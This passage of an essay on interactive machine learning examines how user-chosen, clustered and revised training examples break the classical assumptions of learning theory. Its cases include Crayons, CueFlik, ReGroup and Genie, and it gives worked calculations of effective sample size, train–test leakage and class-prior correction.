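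The classical account assumes that the target concept exists before the data and stays the same whatever the learner does. These users were adjusting the concept to suit the learner, which is a serious problem on that account. Fiebrink and colleagues count it as a benefit of interaction, and for the students they are surely right. A student needs a gesture that reliably triggers a drum sound, and it hardly matters which one. If the model confuses a half-tilt with a full tilt, the student loses nothing by dropping the half-tilt and may save an evening of labelling. All the students went on to use the software successfully in their midterm performances.

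However, the students' satisfaction is weak evidence on this point. On average, they rated their agreement that they could create models that learned what they wanted at 4.6 on a five-point scale. But more than half of them had changed what they wanted along the way, so we can infer little from the score about how well the models would have served their original plans.

Whether an adjusted goal is a success depends, I think we can say, on who had the right to choose it.

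The students were free to choose their own gestures, but a doctor who trains a program to outline tumours can't decide that the faint ones no longer count because the model keeps missing them. The family album is in between. If the program hasn't recognised the woman's uncle since he grew a beard, and she decides that he no longer counts as close family, the model's measured accuracy goes up even though the album gets worse.

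The cellist's sessions show that measured accuracy can mislead while a user is still changing the examples. She rated each version of her models from 1 to 10, and Fiebrink and colleagues compared her ratings with cross-validation accuracy, for which the program repeatedly trains on some of the examples and tests on the rest. On four of the six tasks with enough versions to compare, the correlation was negative, between −0.44 and −0.74. In an early training set for the bow's horizontal position, every example of one class had the wrong label. The set was still easy to learn, so cross-validation gave it a good score, but the model was useless. She found such problems by playing, and rated her final models 10 on all four tasks.

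### A backspace key for training

Users can easily change their minds only if the program lets them go back. *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011) describes a series of studies of CueFlik, a program that re-ranks web images by a visual concept such as "pictures with quiet scenery". The user supplies images that fit the concept and images that don't, and the program learns which visual features, such as colour or texture, group the fitting images together and separate them from the others.

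In an early study, people often kept adding examples after their model had stopped improving, and their final models were worse than their best ones. Many noticed the decline but had no way to return to the earlier state.

The next version therefore let users revise their work by removing examples, undoing and redoing steps, or returning to an earlier model. It also included a history, which showed the top-ranked images for each recent model and a plot of its estimated reliability. Users revised their work in 68% of the tasks where they could, and one participant compared working without revision to typing "on a keyboard without a backspace key". Revision led to better final models in the same amount of time. *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2010), the original report of the experiment, specifies that the improvement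 was for difficult concepts.

The history display did less well. People who had it spent more time and took more steps, but their models were no better overall. Some began trying to make the plot rise, though it came from cross-validation on their own examples, the same kind of measure that was misleading in the cellist's case. One participant admitted to wanting the graph to go up instead of concentrating on the results. Even with revision, final models were still somewhat worse than the best ones people had built along the way.

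Revision also lets users choose labels for their effect on the system. Users are usually asked which class an object belongs to, but the CueFlik researchers proposed that they ask instead how different labels would affect the system, given their goals. A user might then remove a correct example because the ranking looks better without it. An undo therefore doesn't show whether she made a slip, changed her mind or was trying something out, and a learner that treated every undo as a corrected error would often be wrong.

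### Whether to throw old labels away

A program without groups or undo can still respond to changes of mind by training only on recent labels or by giving older ones less weight. Whether this helps depends on why the old and new labels conflict.

Suppose the woman labels 200 randomly drawn photographs without error, changes her mind about the dog, and labels 100 more. With 1,000 candidate rules, including both her old concept and her new one, the formula behind the 200 photographs limits the error, with 95% confidence, to about 9.9 divided by the number of labels. The limit is 9.9% if the system trains on only the 100 new labels. If it trains on only the 200 old ones, the limit is 5% by her old standard, and 5% plus the share of photographs that show the dog by her new one.

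If the dog is in 10% of her photographs, the old labels guarantee only 15%, and she does better to discard them. If it is in 1%, they guarantee 6%, which beats the new labels even though she really has changed her mind. The break-even point is about 5%. (These are upper limits, and the actual errors would probably be lower.)

If she never changed her mind and the labels disagree because she misclicks one time in ten, the recent labels are no more accurate than the old ones, so forgetting the old ones gains nothing. Cutting 300 labels to 100 also makes chance variation in the disagreement rates about 1.7 times as large, because chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels.

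Gradual forgetting has a similar drawback, because it limits how far the learner can average out random errors. If each label counts 1% less than the one after it, a weighted average of the labels varies by chance as much as a plain average of about 199 labels, even if the user supplies many thousands.

She can find out whether she has changed her mind or only misclicked by relabelling a random sample of her old photographs without seeing her earlier answers. Misclicks at a constant rate should change labels in both directions. If six labels change and all six go from "not family" to "family", a result that one-sided would occur by chance only one time in 32. She would probably learn more from looking at the six photographs than from this calculation, particularly if they share a feature, such as a dog.

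A label's age is only a rough guide to whether it is out of date. Her change of mind about the dog doesn't affect her labels for Christmas dinner. If she had put the dog's pictures in a separate group, she could move those nine and keep everything else. CINCER, the method that shows a user the old example most at odds with her new label, might help her find the dog's pictures one at a time, but Teso and colleagues tested it on randomly flipped labels, not on people who had changed their minds.

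## Independence: batches, brush strokes and near-copies

Even if the woman with the photographs labels everything correctly and never changes her mind, the guarantee does not cover her examples, because they are not independent. She marked forty Christmas pictures in a row, and thirty of them came from bursts.

Two examples are independent if knowing one of them doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Examples can be independent without being identically distributed, and the reverse is also possible. If the program draws fifty photographs at random from her 2019 folder and then fifty from her 2024 folder, the draws are independent, but the distribution changes halfway. The program could instead pick a random starting point in the whole collection and take ten photographs in order of date, going back to the beginning if it reaches the end. Each of the ten is equally likely to be any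 photograph she owns, so all ten have the same distribution. But they aren't independent, because if one shows a birthday cake, the next probably does too.

The word "batch" has two meanings here. In batch learning, all the data arrive before training starts, and they may be independent. A batch from a user is usually a cluster of similar items, such as one afternoon's photographs or a single brush stroke. Unlike batch learning, these clusters can violate the independence assumption, whether the program trains once or after every click. People who list examples from memory may also repeat themselves.

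### What 5,000 painted pixels are worth

A biologist wants to check a program that marks cells in microscope images. She paints ten strokes of 500 pixels each on a new image and labels each stroke "cell" or "background". She then counts how many of the 5,000 pixels the program gets wrong. If it is wrong about one pixel, it is probably wrong about the neighbours too, so she has far fewer than 5,000 independent pieces of evidence.

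Let n be the number of pixels, m the number in each stroke, and ρ the correlation between the program's errors on two pixels of the same stroke. Assume that different strokes are uncorrelated, and let σ² be the variance of the result for one pixel. The variance of a stroke's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, which comes to mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The variance of the average over all the pixels is therefore

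(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

An average of independent pixels would have the same variance if their number were

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 499 × 0.5 = 250.5, so her 5,000 pixels are worth about 20 independent ones. At a correlation of 0 they would be worth 5,000, and at 1 they would be worth 10, one for each stroke.

Longer strokes add little information. If the correlation ρ between pixels in the same stroke is 0.5, ten strokes of five pixels are equivalent to 16.7 independent pixels, and ten strokes of 500 are equivalent to 19.96. The extra 4,950 pixels add the equivalent of about three. Ten strokes of any length can never be equivalent to more than 10/ρ independent pixels, which is 20 here. The same 5,000 pixels spread over 100 strokes of 50 would be equivalent to 196.

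Suppose the program gets 10% of the pixels wrong. If the biologist counts 5,000 independent results, her 95% confidence interval for the true error runs from 9.2% to 10.8%. If she counts 20, it runs from about 1% to 32%. If the program had made no mistakes, 5,000 independent results would suggest an error below 0.06%, while 20 would suggest only that it is below about 14%. Clustering doesn't by itself bias the 10% estimate, but it makes the estimate much less precise than she thinks.

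The formula is only a rough guide. Neighbouring pixels are more alike than pixels at opposite ends of a stroke, so no single correlation is right for all pairs, and ten strokes are too few to estimate a correlation well. The correlation also depends on the quantity she is averaging. Two pixels may be almost the same colour, yet a program's errors on them may be unrelated. If the thirty Christmas photographs are six bursts of five, with a correlation of 0.9 within each burst, the formula makes them equivalent to about six and a half independent ones.

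### Crayons: training by painting

Users of Crayons, the painting program by Fails and Olsen, can quickly produce dependent examples. The program was meant for designers who wanted a camera to follow a hand or a laser spot but knew nothing about image processing. A designer paints part of a hand with a "skin" crayon and part of the wall with a "background" crayon, and every painted pixel becomes a training example. An image has about 77,000 pixels, so painting 20 images completely would give over a million examples. In practice, designers produced around 100,000 because they painted only where the classifier needed correcting.

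The program describes each pixel by about 175 features. Six give the pixel's own colour, and the rest describe the colours in squares around it, up to 27 pixels wide. The largest squares around two adjacent pixels share 96% of their area, so the two examples have nearly identical values for the features computed from those squares, even if the pixels' own colours differ.

Crayons learns a decision tree, which sorts pixels by a series of yes-or-no tests such as "is the red value above 140?". To build the tree, the program looks for the feature and threshold that best separate skin from background, splits the examples at that threshold, and repeats the process on each part. To keep each update within three seconds, Fails and Olsen rejected neural networks and boosting (which combines many weak classifiers) because these methods trained too slowly. They also rejected the nearest-neighbour method,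 which looks up the most similar training example, because it classified images too slowly when there were many examples. They sped up tree training by trying only thresholds in the middle 20% of a feature's values. This divides the examples roughly in half each time, so a tree for 100,000 examples is only about 17 levels deep.

The shortcut makes the tree sensitive to how much someone paints in each place. Suppose a designer paints 500 pixels of a dark hand and 4,500 of a bright wall. The best brightness threshold lies between the darkest 500 pixels and the rest, but the middle 20% are all wall. The first split on brightness therefore can't separate hand from wall, and the tree needs several more splits to do so. The extra wall pixels change the tree even though they add almost no information.

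Fails and Olsen gave the program to five people and timed how long they took to reach 98% agreement with images the researchers had labelled by hand. Average times ranged from 39 seconds for a laser spot to 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin. People who painted a little, looked at the result and painted again finished sooner than those who added many pixels between updates. Five users are too few to establish this, but we would expect it, because a stroke in a new place adds more to the effective sample size than a longer stroke does.

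Fails and Olsen accepted a tree that predicts less well in exchange for speed, since designers can quickly correct its mistakes. A comparison reported by Sporring suggests that this choice can make training take longer overall. Ten users trained skin classifiers with two algorithms, one that generalised better to unpainted pixels and another that fitted the painted ones faster. Half the users started with each algorithm. The two groups took on average 3:06 and 3:51 minutes to reach 97.5% agreement with the algorithm that generalised better, and 10:35 and 10:26 with the one that fitted faster. The comparison has no confidence intervals or significance tests, but the difference is about threefold in both groups.

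The likely reason is that a classifier that only reproduces the painted strokes leaves most of the image for the user to correct. Saving a second or two per update doesn't help if she needs many more updates. I think this is strong evidence against the view that interaction makes generalisation unimportant.

Instructions for current painting tools give similar advice about strokes. Karhohs, Cruz and Cimini recommend labelling one pixel at a time instead of scribbling in *Day 3, Exercise 1*, a lab guide to the program ilastik. They are concerned that too much information about one area makes the classifier do badly in slightly different areas, so they advise moving on to other cells and images after about 20 pixels in one region. ImageJ's *Labkit Automatic Segmentation Guidelines* recommend the smallest brush and thin lines, saying that a large amount of training data often results in a poor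 classifier.

Painting more pixels can make the result worse if the learner minimises its total number of errors, because every pixel counts equally. If the user paints 500 pixels of empty background and 20 along the edge of a cell, a rule that gets all 20 edge pixels wrong makes fewer errors than one that gets 25 background pixels wrong. The program could avoid this by giving each stroke the same total weight, whatever its length.

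### Near-copies on both sides of a test

Dependence between examples is most misleading when someone measures accuracy. The usual method is to set aside a random fifth of the labelled examples, train on the rest and test on the examples set aside. Suppose the woman has five nearly identical pictures of a cake and the program puts one of them in the test set. There is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set. A program that looks up the most similar training photograph and repeats its label would pass that test without learning anything about families.

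The size of the problem depends on how many near-copies there are. Under a random split of *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, 75% of the test images would have a near-copy in the training set. If a model were right on 95% of those images and 70% of the others, its measured accuracy would be about 89%, but its accuracy on new images would be 70%.

The remedy is to split the data by group. E-Waste-Bench computed a 64-bit summary of each image's appearance and grouped images whose summaries differed from that of a central image in at most six bits. It then assigned whole groups to either training or testing. The woman's program could do the same with her bursts. Grouping is even easier in a painting tool, which records the stroke that each pixel came from.

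Painting tools don't always do this. ilastik uses a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees each trained on a random part of the data. It estimates each tree's error from the pixels that tree did not use. ilastik's *Pixel Classification* manual calls this estimate "overly optimistic", because the tree has probably trained on similar pixels.

Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, measured how much a random split of pixels can inflate test scores. They used an aerial image of farmland, taken in 204 bands of light, in which each pixel belongs to one of 16 kinds of land cover. Under a random split, 47.69% of test pixels touched a training pixel. The researchers trained ten kinds of model with this split and with one that divided the image into separate blocks with unused strips between them, keeping the amount of training data the same. The average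 F1 score, counting all 16 classes equally, was 0.926 with the random split and 0.779 with separate blocks. The drop ranged from 0.074 to 0.228 depending on the model, so the split also affected how the models ranked. One that ranked third under the usual random split came eighth with separate blocks.

Some of these models take a patch around each pixel as input, so their test inputs can include training pixels. If a patch extends r pixels in each direction, two patches overlap unless their centres are at least 2r + 1 pixels apart horizontally or vertically. The largest squares in Crayons extend 13 pixels, so a test patch avoids overlap only if its centre is at least 27 pixels, horizontally or vertically, from every pixel the user painted. Overlap isn't the only problem, because Faghih and colleagues also tried a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only single pixels, and its score still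 fell from 0.929 to 0.819.

Sensor recordings contain even closer copies. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, walked through a disused silver mine with smartphones that recorded the magnetic field. They trained 112 network configurations to recognise the stretch of gallery from a window of up to 700 readings. If each window starts one reading after the previous one, neighbouring 700-reading windows share 699 readings. The researchers trained the networks under three kinds of split between training and test data, and measured precision, the share of predictions for each location that were right. Median precision was 0.992 with random splits, 0.797 on phones absent from training and 0.532 on people absent from training.

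Copies may explain only part of the difference between 0.992 and 0.532, because a new person walks and carries the phone differently, which also changes the distribution. Spacing the windows further apart tests the effect of copies more directly. When Platte and colleagues increased the step from 2 readings to 100, median precision on random splits fell by 0.256, though the larger step also left the networks with much less training data. The random split was also no help in choosing between configurations, because among the 96 that had learned anything, those that did well on it were no more likely to do well on new phones or new people.

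Medical data shows a similar pattern. In *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, the models' estimates correlated with true blood pressure at about 0.6 when the same person's records could be in both the training and test data. When the models were tested only on people who were not in the training data, the correlations were 0.29 to 0.37. The models had apparently learned to recognise individuals, which is of little use for a new patient.

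The gap can be small. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of brain recordings made with near-infrared light, compared shuffled trials with consecutive blocks of trials from the same person. Mean accuracy was 59.9% with shuffling and 58.6% with blocks, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Grouping can also miss near-copies. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) reports that putting identical purchase descriptions on the same side of the split removed an overstatement of 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points, but descriptions that shared a brand name or most of their words could still be on both sides.

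Which groups to hold out depends on what will be new when the model is in use. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, lists subjects, families, pairs of eyes, devices and recordings as possible groups. The woman's program is only for her, so she has no reason to hold out other people, but she should hold out whole occasions because the program will be used on new birthdays and holidays. The biologist should hold out strokes if she wants the program to finish the image she is painting, and whole images if she wants it to work on next week's images.

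A test can also be too strict. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) cites an argument by Wadoux and colleagues that spatially separated tests can underestimate a map's accuracy when the test points are a random sample of the area. If the biologist's strokes are scattered all over the image, most of the unpainted pixels are close to a painted one, and a test that excludes nearby pixels is harder than the real task. The Kathmandu study reports results from both random and spatially separated splits as bounds on the true performance. I think a fresh random sample of unlabelled cases is better where someone has the time to label it, because near-copies are as common in it as in the rest of the collection. Her painted pixels can't replace such a sample, even if she splits them at random, because they all come from places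 she chose.

### Bursts that overwrite each other

Clusters cause a further problem if the program trains on each burst as it arrives and then discards it. Suppose the program keeps a single estimate of the chance that an outdoor photograph belongs in the family album. After each label it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 1 for "family" or 0 for "not family". The woman labels fifty photographs from a family holiday, 90% of them as "family", and then fifty from a street party, 10% of them as "family".

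After the holiday the estimate is about 0.9, and after the party it is about 0.1. Half of the 100 photographs were family, so labelling them in random order would have given an estimate of around 0.5. In her order, the fifty holiday labels together have a weight of only 0.5% (0.9^50) in the final estimate. Such gradual forgetting can help after a user changes her mind, but here she hasn't changed her mind and nobody has decided that the program should forget.

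The same thing happens in neural networks, where it is called catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same parameters for many kinds of photograph, so adjusting them to suit the street party can make its answers about the holiday pictures worse. The woman may then notice the new mistakes and label another burst of holiday pictures, which pushes the parameters back.

Replay counters this by mixing old examples into each update. If the program stores the holiday labels and trains on one of them for every street-party label, the estimate settles near 0.5. The right mixture depends on how much earlier data there is. After ten equal bursts, training on one old example per new one would give the latest burst half of the updates, although it contains only a tenth of the examples. To reduce its share to a tenth, the program needs nine old examples for each new one, which makes the user wait longer.

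Alternatively, the program can retrain on everything it has stored. Crayons builds a new tree from all the painted pixels each time, so the order of the strokes doesn't affect the tree. RootPainter and Cellpose 2.0, two of the image tools that Sporring reviews, also store corrections and retrain on them. In Cellpose 2.0, a user corrects the outlines in one image, and the program retrains on all the corrected outlines before the user moves to the next image.

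Replay repeats old mistakes and labels that the user would no longer give. It also adds no independent evidence. If the biologist painted ten strokes, the program can train on them a thousand times and they will still provide only as much information as about 20 independently labelled pixels.

### Feedback that repeats the training data

Examples can also be dependent without looking alike. Suppose the woman has labelled five beach photographs, and by chance all five were of her family. The program infers that sand is a sign of family and asks whether she agrees. She remembers the same five photographs and says yes. If the program treats her answer as new evidence, it counts the five photographs twice.

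Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, trace the problem to a combination of three steps. The system shows the user its training data or something computed from them, asks her for feedback, and then treats the feedback as independent of those data. The model then overfits, meaning that it learns accidental patterns in its training examples that don't recur in new cases. A separate validation set doesn't fully prevent this, because it too becomes training data once the user adjusts the model in response to it.

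Daee and colleagues let the user see the model's estimate and then work out how much she added to it. Their model of the user assumes that she combines the estimate with her own knowledge by Bayes' theorem. In terms of odds (a probability p divided by 1 − p), this means

her answer's odds = the machine's odds × the strength of her own evidence.

The system has both sets of odds, so it can divide one by the other and use only her own evidence to update the model.

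Suppose the machine gives a probability of 0.8 that a word is relevant, which is odds of 4. If the user also answers 0.8, the ratio of her odds to the machine's is 1, and the system treats her answer as adding no evidence. A system that assumed her answer was independent would multiply 4 by 4 to get odds of 16, or a probability of 0.94. This double counting can even turn evidence against a word into evidence for it. If she lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.6, she is giving evidence against the word. But 0.6 on its own is odds of 1.5 in favour, so the system that assumed independence would raise the probability to 0.86.

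They tested this on a system that predicts star ratings from the text of reviews of kitchen products. It had 500 reviews to train on and 824 words and phrases to choose from, so there was plenty of room for accidental patterns. Participants used sliders to give the probability that each of 70 words was relevant to the rating. After exclusions, 23 people had sliders that started at 0, and 22 had sliders that started at the machine's estimate. The researchers measured the mean squared error on 4,649 other reviews:

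| Feedback used | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| Sliders starting at 0, answers taken as given | 1.749 |
| Sliders starting at the machine's estimate, answers taken as given | 1.744 |
| The same answers, with the machine's estimate divided out | 1.705 |

The correction reduced the error for all 22 participants. The improvement is small in absolute terms, but it makes the benefit of asking people about 40% larger. The table also shows that, even with double counting, feedback from people who had seen the estimates was about as useful as feedback from people who hadn't, and the correction made it more useful.

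It is less clear that the correction works for the reason given. When people saw the machine's estimates, their answers had an average correlation of 0.46 with those estimates, and the correction reduced this to −0.017. Daee and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the correction removed the dependence on the training data. But the answers of people who never saw the estimates still had a correlation of 0.33 with them, presumably because both the answers and the estimates reflected how words like "great" and "disappointed" relate to ratings. A correction that removes only the double counting should leave some of that correlation.

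Ten of the 22 participants also said that they had not paid much attention to the estimates. If the machine's estimate is 0.8 and someone ignores it but answers 0.8 from her own knowledge, the method treats her answer as adding nothing. Yet the correction helped these people too, which suggests that part of the gain came from giving their answers less weight. The average gain was larger for the twelve who said they had used the estimates, as the double-counting explanation predicts. Comparing the correction with weakening answers by a fixed amount would help to separate the two effects.

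## Identical distribution: examples the user picks

Even if the woman avoids near-copies by labelling only one photograph from each occasion, she still chooses which photographs to label, and people rarely choose at random. Crayons users, for example, painted where the classifier was wrong. *Power to the People* shows a case where this was along the edges of a hand, so edges made up a larger share of the training data than of the image.

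### What has to match

The classical guarantee requires more than that the training photographs come from her own collection. Each combination of photograph and correct label must be as likely to turn up among her examples as among the cases the program will handle. If P(x, y) is the probability of photograph x with label y, then

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x) = P(y) × P(x given y).

If the user skips the screenshots when picking examples, the training data contains a different mix of inputs from the data the model will be used on. The distribution of inputs, P(x), has changed, but the correct label for any particular photograph has not. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

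Class proportions can differ too. Say she is making an album of her grandmother, who appears in 2% of the photographs, and she labels 100 pictures that show her grandmother and 100 that don't. In the training data, P(y) for pictures of her grandmother is then 50% instead of 2%. If she picked at random within each group, P(x given y) is unchanged.

The mismatch is hardest to repair when the answer affects whether a case gets a label. Suppose that for the family album she labels a crowd scene only if she spots a relative in it. Every labelled crowd scene is then "family", even if only a fifth of all her crowd scenes include a relative, so the program learns to label crowd scenes "family". Correcting P(x) or P(y) won't help, because among photographs the program can't distinguish, the labelled ones are more often "family" than the rest.

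### Half of the examples, 2% of the photographs

A program trained on the 100 pictures of the grandmother and 100 others estimates a probability of 0.9 that a new photograph shows her. This would be right if half of the new photographs showed her, but only 400 of the 20,000 do.

A probability of 0.9 from balanced training data means that photographs of this kind are nine times as common among pictures of the grandmother as among the others. Suppose they make up 9% of her pictures and 1% of the rest. The collection then contains 36 photographs of this kind that show her and 196 that don't, so the probability that any given one shows her is 36/232, or about 0.16.

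The general correction is easiest in odds:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds of the class in use / odds of the class in training).

Here the predicted odds are 9, the odds in use are 2/98 and the odds in training are 1. The product is 0.184, which is again a probability of about 0.16.

Without the correction, the program accepts every photograph with a probability above 0.5. If it correctly classifies 90% of the photographs in each class, it accepts 360 pictures of the grandmother and 1,960 others, so about 84% of the album is wrong. With the correction, it accepts a photograph only if the original probability was above 0.98. The correction multiplies all the odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the order of the photographs. If the program only lists the most likely photographs first and lets the user choose, the mismatch in proportions does no harm at this stage.

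She may not know that the class makes up 2% of new cases. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives a procedure for estimating this share from unlabelled cases. The first estimate is the class's share of the training data. The procedure uses the current estimate to correct the classifier's original probability for each new case, then takes the average corrected probability as the next estimate. It repeats these two steps until the estimate barely changes.

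They tested it on artificial data, with a neural network trained on 500 examples of each class. When the first class made up 10% of the new cases, the procedure estimated 14.7%. Using this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true proportions. An overestimate of that size would matter more for a rarer class. If the program estimated that the grandmother was in 6.7% of the photographs instead of 2%, it would correct a probability of 0.9 to 0.39 instead of 0.16.

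The woman could instead count the photographs of her grandmother in a random sample. If she finds ten among 500, the 95% confidence interval for their share runs from about 1% to 3.6%. The corrected probability then lies between 0.08 and 0.25, which is a wide range but far below 0.9.

The formula of Saerens and colleagues also assumes that whoever chose the examples looked only at their class, which users tend not to do. A hospital can meet this assumption by drawing 100 patients at random from those with a disease and 100 from those without. The woman, however, will probably pick clear portraits of her grandmother and leave out pictures where her grandmother is half hidden, so her examples won't represent the class as a whole. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that corrections for class proportions may fail here. It proposes splitting each class into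 subclasses, such as portraits and group pictures, and re-estimating the share of each subclass from unlabelled data. This helps if she picked too many portraits, provided that the portraits and group pictures she picked are each typical of their kind.

### Weighting examples to undo the choice

When the kinds of input differ, the usual remedy is to count some examples more than others. The importance weight of an example is

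weight = share of its kind in the collection / share of its kind among the examples.

Suppose night-time pictures make up 10% of the collection but 80 of her 200 examples. Each night picture gets a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and each of the others gets 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. A rule that is wrong about half of the night pictures and right about everything else makes 40 mistakes on the 200 examples, an error of 20%. With the weights, the 40 mistakes count as 10, so the error is 5%, the same as on the whole collection.

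Weights make an average less precise, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate it. A common measure of the loss is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With the night pictures weighted down, her 200 examples are equivalent to 145. If a third of the collection is screenshots and she labelled only two of them, each has a weight of 33, and the 200 examples are equivalent to about 17. If she labelled none, the formula divides by zero. Weighting can't make up for a kind of case she never showed the program, so the program can only extrapolate from the other kinds or ask her for examples of the missing one.

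The second obstacle is that nobody knows how likely she was to pick each photograph. A program that draws the examples can record the probability of drawing each one and use the inverse of that probability as the example's weight. But the woman picked a Christmas photograph because it was at the top of the screen and a beach photograph because she remembered the day, and she couldn't say how probable either choice was.

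A second classifier can sometimes estimate how over-represented each kind of photograph is by learning to tell the picked photographs from the rest. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) shows how well this can work when there is plenty of data. The task was to train language models to imitate what people write to chatbots. Classifiers were trained to distinguish one collection of conversations from another, then used to select the conversations most like a target collection from a large pool. Models trained on the selected conversations always predicted the target better than models trained on the same number of random conversations from the pool. For three of the seven targets, they also did better than models trained on twice as many random conversations.

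That classifier had the full content of thousands of conversations from both sides. The woman's program has 200 picks, and the pixels don't show some of her reasons for picking. She labelled crowd scenes only after spotting a relative in them. A classifier could learn that she rarely picks crowds and give those scenes more weight, but they are all labelled "family", so the extra weight would make the program's mistake worse.

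### Contacts that nobody chose

Users also leave most items untouched, and because they tend to supply few negative examples, it is tempting to treat the untouched items as negatives. *ReGroup* (Amershi, Fogarty and Weld, 2012) describes a program that did something like this. It helped people create groups of contacts on a social network, for example to share a picture with only some of them. As the user added members, the program learned which characteristics they had in common and suggested more people. Dudley and Kristensson explain that it treated each contact the user selected as a positive example and each one she skipped in the ordered list as an implied negative. It reordered the list after every selection.

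Suppose a user wants a group of her colleagues and has added four. ReGroup moves other people from the same firm to the top of its list. She is looking for one particular colleague, finds her in seventh place and clicks on her name, skipping six others she would have added a minute later. ReGroup's training data now include the five colleagues she added as members and the six she skipped as non-members, although all eleven belong in the group.

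She may also skip a contact because she didn't notice the name or can't remember who it is. Whatever the reason, skipping can cause only one kind of error, which is labeling a member as a non-member. These errors fall where they do the most harm, among people who resemble the ones she chose, because the program lists the likeliest members first.

It is safer to treat the skipped contacts as unlabelled. If every member has the same chance c of being picked, whatever her characteristics, then for a contact with characteristics x

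P(picked given x) = c × P(member given x).

A program can learn the left-hand side from clicks alone and divide it by c to get the chance that a contact belongs. If people like this contact get picked 30% of the time and c is 0.4, the chance that she belongs is 0.75. If c is the same for everyone, the program can rank the contacts correctly even without knowing c. The division also requires c to be the same for everyone, but people probably add their closest friends first, so the ranking would favour members who resemble close friends.

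ReGroup still worked reasonably well. Amershi and colleagues found that it helped people create large and varied groups, while searching by name or scanning an alphabetical list suited small groups whose members were easy to recall. False negatives do less damage in ReGroup because the user adds each member herself. A wrongly demoted colleague only appears further down the list, whereas a program that filled the group automatically would leave that colleague out.

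An item the user passes over is more informative if the program knows that she looked at it and which alternatives she had. *Beyond Labels* (2026) has people pick the most positive or most negative of four displayed words. Picking the most positive word shows that it is more positive than the other three, without implying that those three are negative. In experiments based on people's ratings of words, a classifier reached 75% accuracy after about 700 interactions when it could use such picks, and after more than 2,000 when it had only labels for random words. The reduction in effort is smaller than the reduction in interactions, since reading four words 700 times means up to 2,800 readings.

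ReGroup also sometimes kept suggesting people its users didn't want, a problem that better handling of skips wouldn't solve. Dudley and Kristensson quote the designers' explanation that this happens whenever a model isn't expressive enough to represent the true concept. More labels don't fix a model misspecified in this way, but which labels it gets can matter a great deal.

### Aircraft on a runway

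Harvey and Porter tested this with Genie, an image-analysis tool that learns from painted pixels much as Crayons does. The main task was to separate aircraft from tarmac in a ten-channel image of a runway, which has ten measurements of light for each pixel. The classifier was Fisher's linear discriminant, which multiplies each of a pixel's ten values by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Training sets the weights so that the average totals for aircraft and background are far apart relative to the spread within each class.

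For comparison, the classifier was first trained on pixels drawn at random from a mask showing the correct label for every pixel in the image. It made at least about 47,000 mistakes no matter how many pixels it was trained on, even when it was trained on the whole image. The number of mistakes varied by only about 4,000 between random samples, so an unlucky sample doesn't explain them.

Then an experienced user chose the pixels. The user painted some aircraft and some background, looked at the prediction laid over the image, painted more where it was wrong, and stopped when the prediction no longer seemed to improve. In one run this took nine rounds. Over four runs, each starting in a different part of the image, the first round gave more errors than random sampling, as expected from a biased sample, but later rounds consistently brought the errors below 10,000.

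So training on a small, biased set of pixels led to less than a quarter of the errors that training on the whole image did. Harvey and Porter saw a similar pattern in two other tasks, outlining vehicles in a city and finding dense residential areas. A second user, who had no experience with the tool or with image analysis, didn't match the expert on the aircraft task but consistently got a lower error than training on the whole image did.

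This result calls for caution. It comes from one expert and one novice, and the expert already believed, after years of using the tool, that painting in rounds works better. Both users saw the correct mask before they started, though not while they worked. The researchers counted errors on the same image that the users had painted, so the results measure how well someone can fit a classifier to one runway, not how well the classifier works on other runways. The users could also see the prediction for the whole image and stop at a good moment, an advantage that random sampling doesn't have.

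The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of which pixels the users chose from the effect of how many they chose from each class. Most of the image was background, but the users painted the two classes in much more equal amounts. Some of the improvement may have come from this balance alone, in which case a program could achieve that part by drawing equal numbers of random pixels from each class. Harvey and Porter don't report a comparison with that kind of sampling.

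Still, a drop from 47,000 to under 10,000 is far too large to put down to chance, and it needs an explanation.

### How the whole image can mislead a learner

The effect can occur even when brightness is the only measurement for each pixel. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are background with a brightness of 0, 10% are dull parts of aircraft with a brightness of 2, and 10% are shiny parts with a brightness of 10. Any cut-off between 0 and 2 separates aircraft from background perfectly.

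The learner puts its cut-off halfway between the average brightness of the two classes, which is a simple version of Fisher's method. The background average is 0 and the aircraft average is 6, so the cut-off is 3, and the learner misclassifies every dull aircraft pixel. Adding more random pixels doesn't correct this, because it only brings the estimated cut-off closer to 3.

A user sees that the dull parts are missing and paints more of them. Once she has painted eight dull pixels and two gleaming ones, the aircraft average among her examples is 3.6 and the cut-off is 1.8. The classifier now labels the whole image correctly. If she went on to paint every pixel, the average would return to 6 and the errors would come back. Harvey and Porter say that their users also stopped while the bias in their examples was improving the results.

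Importance weights would also undo her work. Dull and gleaming pixels are equally common in the image, so her two gleaming pixels would get the same total weight as her eight dull ones, and the cut-off would go back to 3. Weighting makes training on a biased sample more like training on a random one, which doesn't help when the random sample gives a worse classifier.

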